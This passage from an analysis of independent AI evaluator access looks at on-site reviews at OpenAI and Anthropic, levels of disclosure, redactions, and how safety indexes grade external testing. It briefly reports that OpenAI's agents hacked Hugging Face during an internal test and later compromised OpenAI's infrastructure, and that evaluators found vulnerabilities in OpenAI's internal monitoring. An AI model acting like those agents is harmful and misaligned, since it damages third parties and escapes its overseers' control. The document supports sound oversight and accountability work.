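This goes further than AEF-1's rule against control by the developer, since a commercial tie can be significant without giving the developer control. A paid contract alongside a billion-dollar investment looks like a significant tie, even if Accenture's fee does not depend on what it finds.

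On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Five days later METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed that review. The review probably came under an earlier agreement, but someone who had seen only the news coverage would have thought Anthropic had no veto over it. Evaluators should state the terms in each report, because an evaluator and a company can have several agreements at once.

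Besides naming Goodfire as an on-site assessor, OpenAI has again allowed evaluators inside the company since Altman's commitment. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation in July and August predates both commitments, and its terms are unusually clear. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. The table combines the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Charnock and colleagues' account of what the evaluators could not do.

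| Question | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Who tested? | Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR; no fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| With what access? | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted; no queries to the model involved, and no direct access to infrastructure data |
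| For how long? | Six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| With what permitted disclosure? | A high-level description of scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The evaluators raised questions in their first private report about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader set of transcripts on a third visit. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but under the original plan it could have stopped after two days, when the evaluators had seen a much less complete record. A right to request more access, which Charnock and colleagues want in every agreement, would have made the result less dependent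 on OpenAI's goodwill.

Even with more time, the evaluators could not have run the model themselves. Transcripts show what an agent did and what it wrote while doing it, but to test an explanation of its behaviour, an evaluator would ideally change one detail of the task and see whether the agent still behaved the same way. An evaluator working on site can therefore have less access to a model than METR had remotely to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could query freely.

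OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigation covered only the days of the incident itself. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The evaluators did not see OpenAI's separate report before its publication and did not check its claims.

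A narrow scope can protect a company more than redaction can, because evaluators cannot report on what they never examined. The published report is unflattering about OpenAI's agents, but the questions most likely to embarrass the company's managers, such as how well they handled the incident, were out of scope. Readers know this because the evaluators had secured at the outset the right to describe their scope.

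The redactions are fairly easy to follow. The evaluators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers can tell the paraphrases from the models' own words but cannot check their accuracy. OpenAI also removed some figures. Where possible, the two sides agreed on wording to describe what was missing, and the report opens with a redaction summary statement like the one in the Frontier Risk Report.

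OpenAI's influence on the investigation report went beyond redaction. After receiving OpenAI's feedback, the evaluators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. By contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report did not affect that report's tone. Some of the edits may have made the investigation report fairer, but readers cannot tell how much its emphasis shifted or in which direction.

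METR also acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting outside evaluators after a serious incident, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. This pressure differs from the fear of losing access to one company, because even an evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again might soften a report so that other companies would still invite outsiders.

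### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an evaluator can publicly report on embedded work. They assume that the developer privately receives the full findings at every level.

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public accountability |
| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may take the review itself as a sign of safety |
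| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot assess the evidence |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions, and possibly the key terms | More work, more exposure and longer disputes over redactions |

An agreement can guarantee much less disclosure than the published report ends up providing. METR and Redwood published a detailed report on OpenAI, but OpenAI could have cut it down to little more than a statement that a review had occurred. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar lesson from this case, that longer reports matter less than clear commitments about what evaluators will disclose and guarantees that developers cannot block the findings.

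An exit clause removes that guarantee. In the version that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer can block the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. This is better for readers than the silent exit in METR's four-company pilot, which would have left no public record. The clause may also make a nervous company more willing to take part.

How much readers can infer from a blocked report depends on what they know about the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of reviews go badly for the developer, and that developers block 75% of those reports and 5% of the others. A reader who sees a bare statement, and knows that an exit clause applied, should conclude that the review probably went badly:

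0.15 / (0.15 + 0.04) ≈ 79%

If the parties had agreed from the start to publish only a statement, the same statement would leave the chance at 20%. An exit clause therefore puts pressure on the developer only if readers know that the clause exists and which level of report the parties originally planned. The evaluator should announce both before the work begins.

Editorial control means the evaluator decides what the report contains. The developer gets a limited period to correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive information, and the evaluator can publish any disagreement that remains. Such control is hard to reconcile with a developer's right to redact everything non-public, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI's powers in the summer would therefore have been too broad to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition of full editorial control,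 even though OpenAI seems to have used them with some restraint.

The evaluator should also state whether the redactions are material to its conclusions. This reveals almost nothing confidential, and it discourages a company from removing the one fact on which an unfavourable finding depends, because readers would then know that something important was missing. To help readers judge whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying, which this statement alone does not tell them, the evaluator could add that the evidence made it more or less worried. In most cases this would still not reveal the evidence itself.

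### Are detailed quarterly reports worth the cost?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously inside developers and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Each report would include the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would respond publicly, stating which of these it intended to adopt and when, and why it was declining any others.

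The authors concede several drawbacks. Detailed reports take more work to write and review, and carry a greater risk of exposing vulnerabilities or trade secrets. Arguments over redactions can delay publication, and the redactions may remove the information readers need to check a conclusion. Some developers may refuse to take part. The authors still think the benefits of embedded assessments substantially outweigh the risks, but they do not quantify either.

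METR's record suggests that delay is a serious problem. If every quarterly report took nine weeks to come out, as the Frontier Risk Report did, the public's latest evidence would be 22 weeks old just before each new report appeared. A ten-day delay, like that between the last visit and the OpenAI report, would reduce the figure to about 14 weeks, but that report covered only one incident at one company.

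Staffing is another constraint. Six of METR's roughly 35 employees are on the Anthropic team. Teams of that size at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take 24 people, about two-thirds of METR, not counting anyone needed to test new models before release. Other organizations could share the work, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but they accept periodic reviews as a stopgap where continuous work is not yet feasible.

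Publishing a list of unaddressed recommendations could also show attackers which weaknesses a company has not fixed. The evaluator could instead publish the subject of each recommendation and how long it has been open, then describe the flaw once the company has fixed it.

There has been less reason since September to worry that developers will refuse to take part. Amodei and Altman have made public promises, and it would now be embarrassing for either of their companies to send evaluators away because their reports were too detailed. The worry remains reasonable for companies that have promised less, and for the first review of a new subject, when neither side knows what the evaluators will find.

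The case for a fixed schedule is stronger than the case for so much detail each time. If evaluators are always on site, no product release or end date sets a deadline for publishing, and a company could keep negotiating over a difficult report for months. With a quarterly deadline, readers would notice a late report. Three months is also California's default interval for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so a public report could draw on some of the same work.

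Evaluators could therefore publish a short report on time every quarter and add the detailed evidence once the parties had agreed on the redactions. The short report would cover the days worked, any access the developer had refused, the main findings, the number of redactions and whether they were material, and the age of each open recommendation. Charnock and colleagues warn that summaries invite pressure to leave things out, such as near misses. A fixed list of contents would reduce that pressure, particularly if it included near misses.

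## Outside groups that grade developers on external testing

Several groups now grade developers partly on outside testing, but a developer gains little in any of these grades by publishing its full access terms. Access has become much easier for evaluators to get. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch rated developers' safety practices, could find only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release. Two years later METR declined to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

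### What has changed since 2024

Stein-Perlman found only one case, in which Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI in a minimal way. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. SecureBio now tests OpenAI's models, but at the time it was still hoping for the chance.

Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators should get deeper access than ordinary users, and that for each safeguard, the developer should either switch it off during the test or openly rely on it when arguing that the model is safe. Stein-Perlman also distinguished evaluation, which uses sets of tests that took evaluators thousands of hours to develop, from red-teaming, in which experts improvise attacks for perhaps ten hours each.

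The first version of the post omitted some outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had described on page 71 of a technical report. Google had paid several unnamed groups and given them access for "a number of weeks". Some worked full time, but others worked only one to three days a week, so they did less work than the length of access suggests. Anyone who grades developers from public documents can miss a passage like this, especially now that system cards have grown to hundreds of pages.

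The Future of Life Institute's latest evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, covers the flagship models of nine companies. Outside evaluators tested four of these models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing, xAI's system card did not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Publication |
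|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought for those who need it | Two to three weeks | OpenAI must approve results from before the release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints, with full chain of thought for alignment tests | Not stated | Evaluator may publish after review and possible redaction |
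| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Helpful-only model | Not stated | Not stated |

Even the longest tests at OpenAI and Google were shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code. These figures are best cases, because the institute asked each company only for the longest and deepest access that any evaluator had. The longest and deepest access may also have gone to different evaluators. For example, one may have had three weeks with the public version while another had three days with a helpful-only model.

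The number of testers a developer names is also a poor guide. Meta named eight, but one of them tested resistance to jailbreaks and four helped with biological risk work that included threat modelling and experimental design. OpenAI's entry lists METR, with a note that METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute publishes its index twice a year, most recently in July 2026. It sorts 37 indicators into six domains. Two of the six indicators in the "risk assessment" domain concern outside evaluators:

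- **Independent Review of Safety Evaluations** covers whether outside experts check the developer's own tests, what they can see, and whether their findings appear unredacted.
- **Pre-deployment External Safety Testing** covers whether independent experts get "meaningful access" before release. The evidence includes who they are, the level and duration of their access, what they are paid and whether they can publish independently.

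The second indicator covers all four questions about an evaluation. In principle, a developer gets credit for having an evaluator, naming it and publishing the terms, but the indicator has no separate score. A panel of seven experts reads the evidence and grades whole domains, with each expert deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averages their grades. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four developers failed.

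The grading scale for this domain is based on the amount of outside review, from "independent review" for an A to "no external review" for a D. It does not mention publishing the terms of that review. An expert who follows the scale closely could give the same grade to a company that fully describes its arrangements and one that only lists its testers.

Better disclosure would raise a company's overall score only slightly. If the experts weighted all six indicators equally, a company that rose from an F to an A on external testing would gain about 0.11 points overall (4.0 / 36), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. By comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points.

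The institute draws its evidence from public documents and a survey with seven questions on external testing. It cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It can also overlook evidence, or use it in one place and not another. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for independent review at all nine companies, although METR had by then published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's entry may be narrowly correct, since those reviews did not cover the capability tests of Claude Opus 4.7. But one expert criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", while elsewhere the index credits Anthropic's safety framework for external reviews of its risk reports.

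OpenAI and Google disclosed that they offer evaluators payment, and the institute described this as a limit on the evaluators' independence. It criticised other companies for disclosing too little about independence and publication. Both criticisms are reasonable, but together they give companies little reason to disclose these terms. Z.ai, which said it had commissioned no outside tests, failed the domain along with three companies that had not answered the survey.

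OpenAI disputes part of the criticism. It gives all its evaluators free use of its models for their work and says that neither side regards this as a financial incentive. It listed UK AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, but not Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. Readers can infer that OpenAI probably paid the last three.

In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, according to the news listed alongside its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Low grades for the industry help make the case for such rules, so the institute has an interest in the results. Outside experts do the grading, and the institute publishes its evidence, so a sceptical reader can check the entries for external testing without relying on the grades. However, the experts' individual grades are confidential,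 so readers can't see how much weight each expert gave to external testing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older index measures how much companies disclose, whether or not their practices are good. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Two indicators concern outside evaluators. They cover whether the developer discloses which external entities evaluated the model before deployment and which parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks.

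As defined, the indicators give both points for naming evaluators, so a developer could earn them by naming a firm that had two days with the public version and no right to publish anything. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered whether external parties evaluated risks at all, so giving points for names is an improvement.

Only two of the 100 points concern outside testing, so the total score shows almost nothing about it. A company could lose both points and still score 98. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Wan and colleagues do report that only some of the companies let third parties evaluate their models before release.

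The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the exercise. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled them with the help of an AI agent that searched for public information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. More open companies may be more willing to take part, but a company that writes its own report can also address each indicator directly, while researchers have to find the answers in its documents.

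One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The paper discloses this on its first page and says that the team had finalised the scores before he joined and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. This is more than AEF-1's checklist requires evaluators to disclose.

### Grading promises and grading reports

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' written commitments on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

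With 65 criteria, the average weight is about 1.5%, so a promise about outside evaluators could raise a score only slightly unless its criterion weighed far more than most. A bigger limitation is that the ratings measure whether companies make commitments, not whether they keep them. OpenAI's rating would not change if it gave every evaluator a helpful-only model for a month without having promised to, and a company that promised the same but gave its evaluators only two days would keep its rating.

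Written promises still matter because SB 53 makes them binding on large developers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions. The ratings give companies a reason to be more specific, but the legal incentive to stay vague is probably stronger, since the only penalty for a low rating is some damage to a company's reputation.

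A fourth scheme grades the reports that developers publish about their tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. About 23 questions apply to a typical test, and three of them are close to the access terms:

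- Does the report specify the exact model version or versions tested?
- Does it specify which safety mitigations were active?
- Does it state how long the developer had to interpret the results before deployment?

The first two questions would make a real difference, and the second would have pointed to the refusals in the first worked example. McCaslin and colleagues expect that the standard could easily extend to other subjects. If it did, the question about versions would reveal that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 does not specify which snapshot METR tested. The third question is less useful for judging an outside test, because a developer could allow itself two weeks to study results that an evaluator had produced in two days.

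The checklist has no question about who ran the test, who paid or who could edit the findings. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a weak test could pass if it was fully described. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write the standard, and their organisations' results often appear in the reports it would be used to grade. They have useful experience, but they also have reason to favour requirements that evaluators can easily meet.

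One proposal in STREAM would help with access terms that are too sensitive to publish. The developer would show the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement would serve much the same purpose as METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions.

| Grader | Credit for having an evaluator | Credit for naming it | Credit for publishing the terms | Weight of external testing |
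|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at each expert's discretion | Not fixed |
| Wan and colleagues (December 2025) | Not separately | Yes | No | 2 points out of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues (December 2025) | Written promises only | Written promises only | Written promises only | Part of 65 weighted criteria |
| McCaslin and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Model version and safeguards | 2 of about 23 questions |

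### Why Anthropic's standing differs between graders

Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index and in the framework ratings, but it falls in the transparency index's seven-member middle group, which averaged 36 points. Graders also disagree about whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher on outside testing alone.

The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, partly because of OpenAI's "diverse engagement with external testing". In the transparency index, Anthropic scored at least as high as OpenAI on both indicators for outside evaluators. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws) and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

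The graders looked at different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 and o3 as the models in the transparency index, whereas the Future of Life Institute examined Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which came out many months later. The graders also used different criteria. A developer that used and named one evaluator could do as well in the transparency index as one that named six, but an expert looking for diverse testing would prefer the developer with six.

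The survey probably matters as well. OpenAI and Google answered all seven questions on external testing, while Anthropic answered two, on who the evaluators were and how they could publish. The Future of Life Institute therefore recorded no duration, payment terms or data protection for Anthropic. For an earlier Claude model, the previous edition included the date on which UK AISI received access, 22 September 2025, and a statement from Anthropic that external evaluations used settings that prevent the storage of content. Anthropic may have kept the same practice for Opus 4.7, but the July edition does not record whether it did.

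OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is therefore partly due to fuller disclosure. It does not show that UK AISI had worse access to Opus 4.7 than OpenAI's evaluators had to GPT-5.5. It is reasonable for Anthropic to lose credit for not disclosing access terms, but a single letter grade for risk assessment does not show whether the company lost credit for giving poor access or for failing to describe it.

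The grades are also out of date, because they came before the on-site investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic's offer of employee-like access to METR.

Anthropic's first places from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are not fully independent evidence. The institute's own panel does the scoring, but for the safety frameworks domain it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so a mistake in that evidence could affect both results. The institute also relies on AI Lab Watch for part of its record of safety research.

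### Have grades changed what developers disclose?

The best evidence that outside graders can get developers to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It was the first edition to ask companies to submit reports, which they could use to publish new information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. New disclosures earned three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, about half of their points. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

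The main areas of improvement were data labour, computing power and usage policies, not outside testing. Some of the gains didn't last. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41, possibly in part because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy.

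The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. A low score seems to put limited pressure on a company that can decline to cooperate and still finish in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

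Developers have disclosed more about access terms in their answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google named three evaluators, whereas the institute's summary of Google's own documents on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers only to "third-party evaluators". OpenAI said that evaluators had higher usage caps than customers, and that outside testing finished only after GPT-5.5 was in broad use inside the company. Meta said its outside tests finished before broad internal use. System cards rarely include this timing, which is one of the most useful facts in the survey given Apollo's argument that testing just before public release comes too late.

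It is harder to show that the companies answered because of the grades. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the "information sharing" domain, so a company does gain by taking part. But Google and OpenAI may have had the answers ready because the EU code requires similar information. And xAI, which had submitted answers for every earlier edition, did not this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

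Press coverage may do little to encourage better access statements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the companies' weakened commitments and then gave the overall grades. A company that wanted better headlines would gain more from restoring a broken pledge than from publishing how long an outside test lasted.

### A tracker for access terms

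No regularly updated tracker seems to focus solely on evaluators' access. AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and the blogger miclchen's list of testing periods covers only one of the four questions. The AI Safety Index comes closest, but it appears every six months, which is too slow to inform decisions about new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within five months of the July edition.

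The institute's seven questions would be a good starting point for a tracker, but developers should answer them separately for each evaluator, so that they can't present one long test as representative of several short ones. Evaluators should receive the same questions. The tracker could then publish both sets of answers within days of a release and show where they differed or where one side had left a blank. It would not need a panel or a grade, and a company could improve its entry by answering the questions it had skipped.
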